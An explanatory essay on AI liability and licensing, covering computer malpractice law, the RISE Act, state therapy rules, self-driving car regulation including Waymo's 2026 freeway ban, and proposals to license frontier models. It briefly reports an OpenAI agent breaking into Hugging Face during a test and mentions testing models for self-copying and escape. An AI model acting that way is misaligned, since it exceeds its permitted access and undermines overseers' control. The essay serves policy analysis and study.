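The first important computer malpractice claim failed in 1979. A National Cash Register (NCR) salesman had studied the operations of Chatlos Systems and advised the company to buy NCR equipment. The system never provided several of the functions he had promised. Kaner (1996) recounts in *Computer Malpractice* that a federal court in New Jersey held NCR liable for breach of contract but refused to recognise a new kind of malpractice. The court reasoned that technical complexity and importance to business were not enough to justify greater liability.

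In *Hosp. Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hosp* (1992), a supplier sued a hospital in a dispute over a computer system, and the hospital counterclaimed for malpractice. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey applied New York's definition of a profession, which requires long training, a licence, a strict code of ethics, a disciplinary system and a duty to put social responsibility before money. These higher standards lead clients to trust professionals more than ordinary businesses. Computer consultants did not meet the definition, so the court dismissed the malpractice claim, though much of the hospital's contract claim survived.

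Judges rejected malpractice claims against programmers partly because programmers had no licence. Knight and Leveson opposed licensing partly because it would expose programmers to those claims, and they feared that juries and insurers would end up deciding what good engineering was.

A few courts disagreed. In 1986 an Indiana court compared custom programming to a lawyer's advice, and in 1989 a federal appeals court allowed a claim against an accounting firm that had helped a client choose a computer system. Kaner counted between one and five successful computer malpractice cases in the United States, depending on the definition. In 2014 a federal court in Minnesota rejected Monsanto's malpractice claim against a software company, treating the 1989 decision as a case about accountants.

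In *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI*, Tobey (2018) thinks the Minnesota court misread the earlier case, because the appeals court had judged the firm by its expertise in computers. Tobey expects the distinction to become harder to maintain anyway. If software replaces a doctor's judgment, patients will still want a professional to answer for mistakes, and the programmer may be the closest person left to hold responsible.

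Malpractice claims would help some victims in ways that negligence claims do not. Kaner notes that courts often enforce a contract that limits damages for ordinary negligence but refuse to do so for malpractice. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) adds that malpractice claims are exempt from the usual rule against recovering purely financial losses. That exemption would matter to a business whose accounting agent pays the wrong supplier, because product liability usually excludes such losses.

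### What a professional standard needs

A malpractice claim normally begins with a professional's duty to a client. The client then has to prove what competent members of the profession do in such a case, usually through expert witnesses, and that the defendant did not do it.

Bryan Choi, who teaches law and computer science at Ohio State University, explains how malpractice differs from ordinary negligence in *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics*. If a home inspector follows the industry's standard checklist and misses a serious fault, a jury can decide that the checklist was inadequate. If a doctor follows accepted medical practice, the jury cannot replace that practice with its own idea of good medicine. Choi calls the doctor's standard "customary care" and the inspector's "reasonable care".

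Suppose an AI developer tests a diagnostic system on 5,000 cases, as its competitors do, and the system then misses a rare disease. Under a reasonable care standard, a jury could find that the whole industry should have used 20,000 cases. Under a customary care standard, the patient would need an expert to testify that competent developers already do more. The developer could also rely on a minority method if a recognised school of practitioners accepts it.

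Choi would apply customary care where experts have to rely on judgment because the science is uncertain, where bad results are inevitable even with competent work, and where society needs the service anyway. Doctors meet this test, but electricians don't because they largely agree on how to prevent fires. Choi thinks software developers meet it too, since nobody can write a complex program without hidden errors. He rejects the idea that customary care is a reward for prestige or a licence, because courts developed it when doctors and lawyers had little of either.

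Choi is less sure about AI. In *AI Malpractice* (2024), he explains that developers choose a learning method and its settings, and collect and clean the data. The training process then produces the model without line-by-line design. The developers' choices often rest on trial and error, which favours a professional standard. But they make fewer of them than conventional programmers do, and they have better measures of error. Experts might therefore agree on standards clear enough for ordinary negligence law.

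The third condition troubled him more because, when he wrote, he did not think society depended on AI as it depends on medicine. He compared AI to early aviation, for which an influential American summary of the law recommended strict liability in 1938, when aircraft were dangerous and not yet essential. He wanted strict liability for AI too, until it became part of ordinary life. Oddly, developers would then face a more lenient standard once the public could no longer avoid their products.

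The usual objection to AI malpractice is that developers have no settled customs for a court to apply. Choi accepts that early AI standards are vague. According to the US government's voluntary framework for managing AI risks, for example, experts lack agreed ways to measure those risks. But he sees disagreement as a reason to use the customary care standard, because it lets courts accept several methods while still punishing obviously bad work. Trials would also make AI experts explain under oath what their industry does.

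This answers the objection only where developers have at least a few recognisable schools of practice. A method that one laboratory adopted last month is hardly a custom, and an expert who testifies that all developers are guessing gives a court little help. A small industry can also agree on a low standard, and many of the potential expert witnesses work for the companies that set it.

The duty to a client is also hard to apply to the maker of a general-purpose model, who may have millions of users and may harm people who never used it. Sharma (2025) goes further than Choi and proposes deliberately turning AI engineering into a profession. That could give the field a code of ethics and disciplinary bodies, but engineers inside a company would still have to choose between its deadlines and their duties to people they never meet.

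### The RISE Act and the professional as a check

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *RISE Act of 2025* in the US Senate on 12 June 2025. The bill would protect a developer from civil claims over errors its AI product makes when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. Lummis's office argues that professionals should check what the system produces and take responsibility for their own advice.

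To qualify, a developer would have to publish two documents before releasing the product. A model card would describe the training data, tests, performance, intended uses and limits. A model specification would contain the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including hidden prompts and the guidance for people who rate its answers during training. The developer could black out only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would also have to tell professionals about known failures and suitable uses.

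The developer would have 30 days to update these documents after it released a new version or discovered a serious new kind of failure. Suppose it learns on 1 March that its software misses tumours on scans from one type of machine, and tells no one. A patient harmed on 10 April could sue if an update by 31 March would have prevented the harm. A patient harmed on 20 March, before the deadline, probably could not sue unless the developer's silence was reckless.

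The idea behind the bill is sensible because a doctor who knows the patient can notice when a recommendation makes no sense, and the promise of immunity gives developers a strong reason to disclose what doctors need to know. The required model card would also have to be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's peers. If many companies published these cards, courts would gain some of the evidence of accepted practice that AI malpractice law lacks.

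But a doctor who knows a tool's general limits still cannot tell which of its answers are wrong. Tobey points out that the best systems are valuable because they find patterns people cannot see, so some of their correct advice will look mistaken. If a radiologist uses the software as any competent colleague would and it misses a tumour, the radiologist has committed no malpractice and the developer is immune, so the patient has nobody to sue.

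The RISE Act's immunity would also cover ordinary carelessness by the developer, since it excludes only recklessness and wilful misconduct, and it would override state law. A similar rule for medicines is narrower. A drug company can usually meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor, but patients can still sue over a contaminated batch. Limiting the immunity to claims about inadequate warnings would preserve most of the incentive to disclose without protecting a badly built product.

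The bill also defines an error oddly, as false or incomplete output that a reasonable developer "could foresee would cause harm", or any failure to do what the product claims to do. The immunity would therefore clearly cover foreseeable mistakes, which are the most likely to support a negligence claim. It might not cover harm that nobody could foresee, although negligence law would seldom help those victims either.

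The RISE Act was still in a Senate committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup. Newer proposals in Congress would place more responsibility on developers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws.

### Work reserved for people

The RISE Act assumes that a human professional remains in charge, and some states now require this, extending an old principle. In 1995 the Supreme Court of South Carolina found that a woman who was not a lawyer had practised law by helping clients fill in forms from a computer program. She could legally sell software with blank forms but could not advise people how to complete them. Kaner concluded that a company whose program offered medical or legal services might face a medical or legal malpractice claim, even if computer malpractice did not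 exist.

Illinois's 2025 Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy and bars companies from offering it to the public through AI alone. A therapist may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but needs the patient's written consent if the AI records or transcribes a session. The therapist may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with patients, make treatment decisions or identify patients' emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it.

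California's AB 489 bars developers and deployers from using titles or phrases that suggest an AI system has a healthcare licence, or that a licensed person is giving the advice when none is. The law could apply to a chatbot that calls itself a psychologist, as a character allegedly did in the *Garcia* case. It does not stop a chatbot from discussing depression if the chatbot makes no such suggestion.

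| | RISE Act | Illinois law | California's AB 489 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Developers who disclose enough are immune when professionals use their tools | Only licensed people may provide therapy | AI may not imply that it has a healthcare licence |
| Enforcement | Developers use it as a defence in court | State fines of up to $10,000 per violation | Action by healthcare licensing boards |
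| Status | In a Senate committee in June 2026; not law | In force since August 2025 | In force since January 2026 |

The Illinois law gives patients more protection by keeping a person who can lose their licence in charge of treatment, whereas Utah waived its rules so that software could renew prescriptions. But under the Illinois law, someone who cannot find or afford a therapist may get no help, or may turn to a general chatbot that avoids calling its conversations therapy. The law exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, and it is hard to say where a sympathetic chatbot crosses that line. California leaves more help available but relies on people to remember that a confident answer did not come from a clinician.

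### When everyone followed accepted practice

A professional standard can keep up with AI better than a detailed statute because it can change without a legislature amending the law. If careful developers begin to test agents in sealed environments, experts can tell the next jury about this practice, and a company that still skips the tests may lose.

The customary care standard works much less well when an agent does something unexpected. Suppose a law firm uses an agent to organise evidence, and it deletes 3,000 emails it wrongly classifies as duplicates. The developer tested the agent as its competitors do, and the lawyers checked a sample of its work as other lawyers do. Nobody has committed malpractice under that standard, so the client bears the loss. The client could at least argue under ordinary negligence that the whole industry should have kept backups.

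Choi gives little weight to the defence that the model's unpredictable behaviour broke the causal link between the developer and the harm. A developer who releases a volatile system without proper controls is probably still responsible, even if nobody could have predicted the exact accident. But this deals only with causation, and the client must still prove that the developer was careless, which is hard if accepted practice did not include the missing control.

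Malpractice law seems to suit the lawyers better than the developer in this example. The lawyers had a client, a recognised profession and a choice about how much to delegate, and a court can compare that choice with what other lawyers do. The developer made a few decisions months earlier about a system that thousands of firms would use in different ways. Strict liability would let the client recover from the developer without proving that any of those decisions was careless, if the law covered the loss.

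## Self-driving cars and the licensing of a machine driver

The United States licenses drivers but not programmers, and it is not obvious who should hold a licence when a car drives itself. In February 2016 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, accepted that the machine could be the driver under some federal rules.

Google asked NHTSA how the federal safety standards applied to a car it was designing without a steering wheel or pedals. The standards defined the driver as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system", a definition that nobody in Google's car would meet. Google suggested that NHTSA could ignore references to a driver, apply them to the self-driving system, or apply them to whoever sat at the front left. NHTSA (2016) chose the self-driving system, reasoning that if no occupant can drive, the driver is "whatever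 (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving".

This reading did not get the car approved. One standard requires a foot control for the brakes, so the car would have failed it however well the software braked. Another requires drivers to have a view behind the vehicle. NHTSA agreed that the system could receive this view instead of a person, but it could not accept that the car complied because it had no test for whether the sensors showed as much as mirrors would. It invited Google to apply for exemptions in the meantime. The interpretation covered only the design in Google's letter, and NHTSA could revoke it if new facts emerged. Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx called the interpretation "significant" but stressed that manufacturers still had to prove that their cars met federal standards, according to IndustryWeek's *Google Car Could Be Its Own Driver*.

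The letter concerned the rules on how companies build cars. It did not license the machine or make it responsible for anything. NHTSA described the system as "an item of motor vehicle equipment", and the machine driver was legally still part of the product.

### Why automation breaks the old division

Traffic law traditionally treats the car as a product and the driver as a licence holder. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, NHTSA checks some of them and oversees recalls, and the states license drivers. British law makes a similar division, but the authorities approve each type of car before sale.

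The software that drives a driverless car is part of the car, so a check on the product now has to cover judgment as well as brakes. A short driving test works for people because examiners can assume a lot about them. Someone who can merge safely into traffic will almost certainly understand a row of traffic cones, but examiners can't assume this about software. Thousands of cars can also share the same software and make the same mistakes, while a bad human driver endangers people from only one car at a time.

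The usual traffic penalties do not suit manufacturers either. In 2024 the California legislator Philip Ting proposed making manufacturers answer in traffic court for their cars' violations. Jasperson (2024), writing for the Judicial Council, which sets policy for the state's courts, objected that traffic penalties are designed for individuals. Courts typically pursue unpaid fines by taking money from wages or suspending a driving licence, and a manufacturer has neither. He also thought a court case was a slow way to tell a company that its cars were malfunctioning. The council dropped its opposition after legislators took the process out of the courts.

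### Where Britain puts the driver's duties

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* divides the driver's job among several parties. Addleshaw Goddard's *Why is the AV Act important?* explains that a self-driving car still needs the ordinary approval for its type. The Secretary of State can then authorise it for automated use if it passes a "self-driving test", meaning it can travel autonomously, safely and legally.

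The government must base this test on safety principles that aim for at least the standard of "careful and competent human drivers", according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. That standard is higher than the average driver's, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Each authorisation names the features that passed and the places and circumstances in which they can drive. A car might be allowed to drive itself on motorways in dry weather, for example, but not in towns.

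Every authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, the company that puts it forward. This can be the manufacturer, the software developer or a partnership between them, according to Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*. The company must ensure that the car continues to pass the test, so an update that makes the car drive worse could put the company in breach.

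Some self-driving features need a user-in-charge, a person in the car who could take control but is not driving. If the car runs a red light while driving itself, that person commits no offence. This immunity covers only how the car drives, so the user-in-charge keeps a driver's other duties, such as staying sober. A car with no user-in-charge needs a licensed operator to oversee its journeys, and it is an offence to use the car without either a driver or that oversight.

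| A human driver's duty or liability | Car with a user-in-charge | Car without one |
|---|---|---|
| Driving safely and legally | Authorised self-driving entity | Authorised self-driving entity |
| Taking over when the system cannot cope | User-in-charge | No one in the car; the licensed operator oversees the journey |
| Being licensed and fit to drive | User-in-charge | The operator holds a different kind of licence |
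| Compensating victims of a crash | Insurer | Insurer |
| Losing permission after bad driving | The car's authorisation is at risk | The car's authorisation is at risk |

The insurer's role comes from an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. According to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the Secretary of State can order companies to provide redress if they break the rules and road users suffer loss, or even "inconvenience" or "annoyance". According to Taylor Wessing's *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act*, the government can also withdraw, change or suspend an authorisation if the car commits a traffic infraction, and can act temporarily on suspicion alone.

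This arrangement achieves much of what supporters of electronic persons wanted, because a victim does not have to work out which company caused the crash. Its weakest point is probably the handover, because the law relies on the person in the car to take over, and someone who has watched a film for an hour may be slow to understand why they need to.

No one can yet say how well the Act works, because most of the system is not running. Ministers still have to set the details through secondary legislation, and the government aims for full implementation in 2027, according to a summary Carrilho updated in September 2026.

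### California's permits and notices

California has licensed driverless services for several years. In September 2021 its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gave Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, a permit to charge for autonomous services. The same department licenses human drivers. Companies also need permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers (California DMV, 2021).

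California adopted stricter rules in April 2026. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes three stages: tests with a safety driver, tests without one, and commercial service. A company must drive 50,000 miles at each test stage, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

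The permit specifies where and how the cars may drive. The rules in California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* require a company to apply again before it adds a new area, type of road or vehicle model, or raises the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. The list does not include new versions of the driving software, so Waymo could apparently retrain its system and send it onto the same roads without a new application, much as Doctronic can adjust its prescribing software in Utah. The permit has no expiry date.

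Until July 2026, the police could do little about a driverless car's moving violations. AutoSpies (2026) recounts that in September 2025 an officer in San Bruno watched a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn but had no driver to cite. Officers can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which identifies the car and the alleged violation. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent.

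Neither the statute nor the DMV's rules attach a fine to the notice, although AutoSpies calls it a ticket. The notice also creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, according to Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*. It mainly serves as evidence about whether the company should keep its permit, so it is more like penalty points on a licence. This is sensible for a company with thousands of cars, since a $200 fine would mean nothing to it, but a pattern of 50 notices could lead to it losing permission to operate in a city. The weakness is that an officer has to see the violation.

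The DMV can also restrict a permit without suspending it, by limiting the fleet's size, its hours or the roads it uses, or by requiring a human test driver. It can do this immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard". The company can request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, but the restriction stays in place meanwhile.

### Waymo's cars and the closed lanes

In 2026 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that were closed for construction. Waymo describes the first cases in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April, cars in Phoenix passed signs for closed ramps six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day and decided on 8 June to issue a recall. It began updating the software on 16 June, returned to freeways on 25 June and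 finished updating all 3,871 affected cars on 29 June.

The fix did not end the problem. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) reports from the later recall documents that eight more incidents occurred in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Another car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways. It cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, which it said had continued despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the incidents in May (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). The order covers both driverless testing and commercial service (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway trips in all five areas where it had offered them, including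 Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other, which followed a collision, concerned junctions where police direct traffic by hand. Waymo had already finished the software update for the second problem on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo owns the fleet and updates it remotely, so nobody had to bring a car to a garage.

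| | California's restriction | The recall for closed lanes |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | Waymo's permission to drive | The driving system, as a defective product |
| Who acted | The DMV | Waymo |
| Date | 11 November | 19 November |
| Grounds | Repeated incidents that amounted to an imminent hazard | A safety defect that Waymo reported |
| Area | California | The whole country |
| Immediate effect | No driverless freeway trips | No freeway trips while Waymo develops a fix |
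| How it ends | Waymo satisfies the DMV that it has corrected the problem | Waymo installs a fix, which NHTSA can later investigate |

### Speed, evidence and effect

The DMV's restriction came 41 days after the first incident in October, and the recall came 49 days after it. Sources differ on when three cars entered a closure on Route 101. The DMV said 5 November, six days before the restriction, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). KQED's timing better fits 9 November, two days before the restriction, and the recall documents also list three incidents that day. In May, Waymo's own safety committee had restricted freeway driving within a day, faster than either the DMV's restriction or the recall.

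The DMV could move quickly because it did not need to know why the cars kept entering closed lanes. In a recall, the manufacturer eventually has to identify and correct a defect, which is harder when the fault lies in how a trained system weighs one danger against another. In its report on the earlier recall, filed on 2 July, Waymo attributed the problem partly to the system giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Until engineers have a better fix, the recall, like the restriction, keeps the cars off freeways.

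The two procedures also differ in who has to prove that the problem is solved. After the June recall, federal product law let Waymo decide for itself when its cars could return to freeways. Under the November restriction, it has to convince the DMV first. This matters because an update may not solve the problem. Waymo had already recalled its software in December 2025 because cars were passing stopped school buses, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records that all the affected cars already had the update. NHTSA is now investigating whether the update worked, because most of the violations happened after Waymo had installed it.

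But the recall has a wider reach than California's order, which did not protect a road worker in Phoenix. Waymo stopped freeway trips there voluntarily. The recall also puts the defect on a national record and obliges Waymo to develop a remedy, whereas a restriction only keeps the cars away from the danger.

The restriction may also reduce safety. Waymo says its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If this also holds on freeways, some passengers who switch to an ordinary taxi will be less safe. California's imminent-hazard test does not require this comparison, but the British principles also include the goal of improving overall road safety.

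The DMV still had a good case. A low average crash rate is little comfort to the people working behind the cones, who bear most of this risk. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 closed-lane incidents, but with so few incidents, the true chance of an injury in each could still be almost one in four.

California's rules connect the two procedures. A company that files a federal defect report must send the DMV a copy the same day, and the DMV may immediately suspend the permit for cars with an open recall of their driving technology. Since the closed-lane recall appears to cover Waymo's whole fleet, the DMV could probably have taken every Waymo car in California off the road over a fault that only matters on freeways, but it chose the narrower measure. A harsher regulator could make companies reluctant to report defects, because each report would put their permits at risk.

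### What made this licensing possible

In both Britain and California, the licence for a self-driving car belongs to a company. Britain authorises the car but makes a company answerable for how it drives, and California issues its permit to the manufacturer. The machine does the driving, but the company has the duties, the money and something to lose. This resembles an employer's vicarious liability, except that regulators can also act before anyone is hurt.

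Licensing a machine driver was probably possible mainly because driving is a bounded task. Driving already has a long written code of conduct, so nobody had to define bad driving for machines. Regulators can count test miles and compare crashes with those of human drivers. They can also withdraw part of a permission, as California did when it removed freeways and left city streets. A general office agent that can write contracts, hire staff and move money has no comparable set of limits. A car that cannot handle a situation can usually pull over and stop, but an agent that stops halfway through a company's payroll may cause a new problem.

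Machine drivers are easier to license because the state already decides who may use public roads, and because other people can see bad driving. Police officers, road workers and other motorists saw Waymo's cars make mistakes, and a video of the car that tried to pass the police spread widely, as Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. When an AI agent makes a similar mistake on a company's servers, only the company may know.

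Waymo also controls its whole fleet, so it could take every car off the freeways at once. Privately owned cars will be harder to manage, and California already addresses this by requiring manufacturers to stop such a car from driving itself until it has the latest safety updates.

Having an existing licensing body was of limited help in regulating self-driving cars. The DMV had legal powers, inspectors and a relationship with the police, but its eye tests and road tests were useless for software, and the traffic courts asked to be left out. Britain has licensed drivers for more than a century, yet it is taking at least three years to put its Act on self-driving cars into operation. Proposed licensing schemes for developers of general AI models would have even less to build on, because those models have no fixed task and mostly work out of public view.

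## Proposals to license developers of the most capable models

Lawyers and legislators have proposed licensing general AI models, or the companies that build them, for about a decade, but no US legislature has done so. The idea was most prominent in 2023, when the head of OpenAI asked senators for a licensing requirement, and parts of it returned in the federal drafts of 2026.

A licence differs from other kinds of oversight because the company must wait for the authority's approval before releasing its model. If the company can release the model unless someone objects, the authority can only block the release, and must notice the danger in time to do so.

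### Two early schemes

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Andrew Tutt, then a lawyer at the US Justice Department, proposed a federal agency modelled on the FDA. He suggested sorting algorithms into five types, from programs that follow fixed instructions to systems that can improve themselves. The agency would leave most of them alone. For the rest, it could set standards, require disclosure or, in the most dangerous cases, require approval before release. For example, it might approve a driving algorithm only for motorways and punish a company that marketed it for city streets.

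Tutt relied heavily on the FDA's history. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze, without testing the mixture. More than 100 people died, most of them children, and Congress then authorised review before sale. In 1960 another company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. The FDA delayed approval for a year because the company's claims did not match even basic animal trials, and during that year evidence emerged that the drug caused severe birth defects. Congress tightened the rules on trials soon afterwards. Tutt argued that Congress should not wait for an algorithm to cause a similar disaster.

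The history is a good argument for checking before release, but drugs are easier to check than AI models because a drug has a fixed composition and treats named conditions. Tutt would have required proof that an algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use, which raises the same difficulty that the AI Act has with general-purpose models.

Showing that a system is safe at even a single task can take a lot of evidence. Tutt's sample standard for a self-driving car was fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, with 95 per cent confidence. A car that never had a fatal accident would have to drive about 265 million miles to meet that standard (3 ÷ 1.13 × 100 million). There is no equivalent amount of testing for a model whose worst failure would be to help one person, once, to make a biological weapon.

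Matthew Scherer had published a milder scheme a year earlier, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016). Certification would be optional. A developer who wanted it would give an agency the system's source code and test results, and the agency would run its own tests. If a certified system hurt someone, the victim would have to prove negligence. Everyone who developed, sold or operated an uncertified system would be strictly liable, and the victim could collect the full amount from any of them.

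Suppose a hospital runs an uncertified system that causes $3 million of damage, and the system's developer is bankrupt. The hospital might have to pay all of it, so hospitals would have a strong reason to buy certified systems. A public fund would pay successful claims over certified systems if every responsible company was insolvent.

Scherer's proposal also covered systems modified after certification. A court would first decide whether the system still matched a certified version when it caused the harm and, if it did not, where in the distribution chain the change had happened. Companies before that point would still be liable only for negligence, while those from that point on would be strictly liable.

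Developers could test uncertified systems without strict liability if they followed the agency's rules, which might bar tests on networked computers. That exemption looks more important now that an OpenAI agent has broken into Hugging Face during a test. A company whose test broke the rules would apparently have lost the exemption.

Scherer's scheme would let companies sell AI without permission, so it is not a licence. It depends on companies being able to pay for the harm they cause. A company worth $10 billion that could cause $500 billion of harm has little financial reason to worry about the last $490 billion. Scherer accepted that a stricter system like the FDA's might be necessary if AI posed a catastrophic risk.

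### Who wanted a licence in 2023

The idea reached the US Senate on 16 May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Judiciary subcommittee that he would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and let it take the licence away. Justin Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) records a range of reactions:

| Speaker | View of a licence | Main reason |
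|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | For, above a threshold | Much more powerful systems are coming |
| Gary Marcus, New York University | For, with monitoring after release | Someone outside the company should check what reaches 100 million people |
| Christina Montgomery, IBM | Mostly against | The law should regulate risky uses, and existing agencies can start now |
| Senator Lindsey Graham, Republican | For | The threat of losing a licence makes companies careful |
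| Senator Mazie Hirono, Democrat | Unsure | The technology seemed too vast for any scheme she could picture |
| Senator Josh Hawley, Republican | Sceptical | Companies usually capture their regulators, so let victims sue |

Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can simply decide to build a plant. When he pressed Montgomery on whether companies should need a licence for such tools, she said "potentially, yes" for some of them, but she did not think a new agency was necessary. The law firm Pillsbury lists Graham, Dick Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker as supporters of a federal AI agency at the hearing.

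Altman told Hirono that he wanted to license systems closer to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, rather than models with the capabilities of the time. Marcus was more worried about existing products. He would have let research continue but delayed mass release until a company had made a convincing case for safety.

Montgomery's preference for regulating uses is close to the European Commission's approach of 2021. Hirono pointed out that regulating uses has a weakness, because the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. If the model itself were licensed, regulators would not have to predict which use a customer will choose.

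In September 2023 Hawley and the subcommittee's chairman, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, published a short *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. It proposed an independent body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. According to Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*, the body could audit companies seeking licences, and people harmed by AI could also sue. The framework thus combined the lawsuits Hawley had wanted in May with the kind of regulator he had distrusted.

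The industry's enthusiasm for licensing did not last, and in May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

### From the threshold to suspension

Anderljung and colleagues gave the idea its fullest academic treatment in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), published two months after the Senate hearing. Several of the writers worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. *Frontier AI Regulation* defined frontier AI as highly capable general models that might have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety.

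"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (2023) argued that the most capable models would be hard to regulate by ordinary means because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and models can spread quickly. It recommended safety standards, registration and reporting, and ways to enforce compliance. Enforcement might include requiring a licence to release a frontier model, or even to train one.

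Congress has not enacted a licensing law for AI, though the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a full model bill in April 2024, with permits issued by a new federal agency. The proposals of 2023 already suggest how such a law would work:

1. **Threshold.** The law decides who needs a licence, either by the amount of computation used in training or by what the model can do.
2. **Application.** The company describes the model, its risk assessment, its security and its plans for release.
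3. **Tests.** The company, the agency and outside experts look for dangerous abilities. Altman suggested testing whether a model can copy itself and escape. Marcus wanted independent scientists to judge whether the benefits outweighed the harms.
4. **Conditions.** The agency might limit the first release to a million users, require the company to watch for misuse, or forbid it to connect the model to certain tools.
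5. **Suspension.** If the company breaks the conditions or a new danger appears, the agency restricts the licence or takes it away.

Altman thought computation was the easiest threshold to use. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token, or fragment of text. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 calculations, or 1.2 × 10^26. Under a threshold of 10^26, its developer would need a licence. The developer of a model half that size, trained on the same text, would not, even if better methods made the model just as capable.

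Altman preferred a threshold based on abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. This is closer to the danger, but a company learns what a model can do only after training it. Abilities are therefore the better test for a licence to release a model, though computation is more practical for a licence to train one. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* asked for specific criteria in the law and for an oversight body that could adjust the thresholds.

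The proposals are less clear about whether the licence would cover the company or each model. A company licence would resemble the FDA's abandoned Pre-Cert programme, and a good company could still release a bad model. Licensing each model is hard to distinguish from approving a product. The mention of GPT-4 suggests that senators had both in mind.

Suspending a model is easy if it runs on its developer's own computers, since the developer can switch it off. But an agency will hesitate to do so if it knows that thousands of businesses have built their services on the model. A partial restriction, like California's order that kept Waymo off freeways but not city streets, would be easier to use. For instance, the agency could stop a model from running code but still let it answer questions.

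### Would a licence protect the companies that asked for it?

Marcus shared Hawley's worry about capture at the hearing, warning of rules that would do little except keep out small companies. A $20 million compliance cost would be negligible for a company that spends $10 billion a year, but would take 40 per cent of the money of a start-up with $50 million.

A high licensing threshold solves most of this problem, because companies that can afford the largest training runs can also afford to apply. Altman said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. A high threshold does less to limit the industry's influence over the tests. When Senator John Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules, Altman replied that he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people. An agency staffed on the industry's advice might be lenient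 even if no one behaved improperly, which is why the Blumenthal and Hawley framework called for strong conflict-of-interest rules.

Some opponents reject licensing altogether. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued against it in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*.

### Models that anyone can download

Licensing is harder to apply to open-weight models because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make the model work, so anyone can download, run and alter them. Once other people have copies, an agency can't suspend the model and the developer can't monitor its use. A licence that required both suspension and monitoring to be possible would in practice ban open-weight models above the threshold.

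That would be a real loss, because outside researchers can study these models closely and small companies can use them without depending on a competitor. Altman wanted to spare the open-source community, and a high threshold would spare most of it for a while. The largest open models would need a stricter test before release than models that stay on their developers' servers. Examiners should assume, for example, that someone will remove the safeguards, and judge what the model can do without them.

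An American licence also doesn't bind a Chinese company that publishes its weights in China. Altman saw the limited supply of advanced chips as a way for the United States to bring other countries into a common system. That leverage might slow the training of foreign models, but it could not recall those already published.

### Tests, speech and expertise

An agency that grants or refuses licenses needs a standard for deciding, and there is no agreed standard for loss of control or help with weapons. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one, because a better prompt might later reveal it. Licensing therefore risks becoming what AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* calls "check-box certification".

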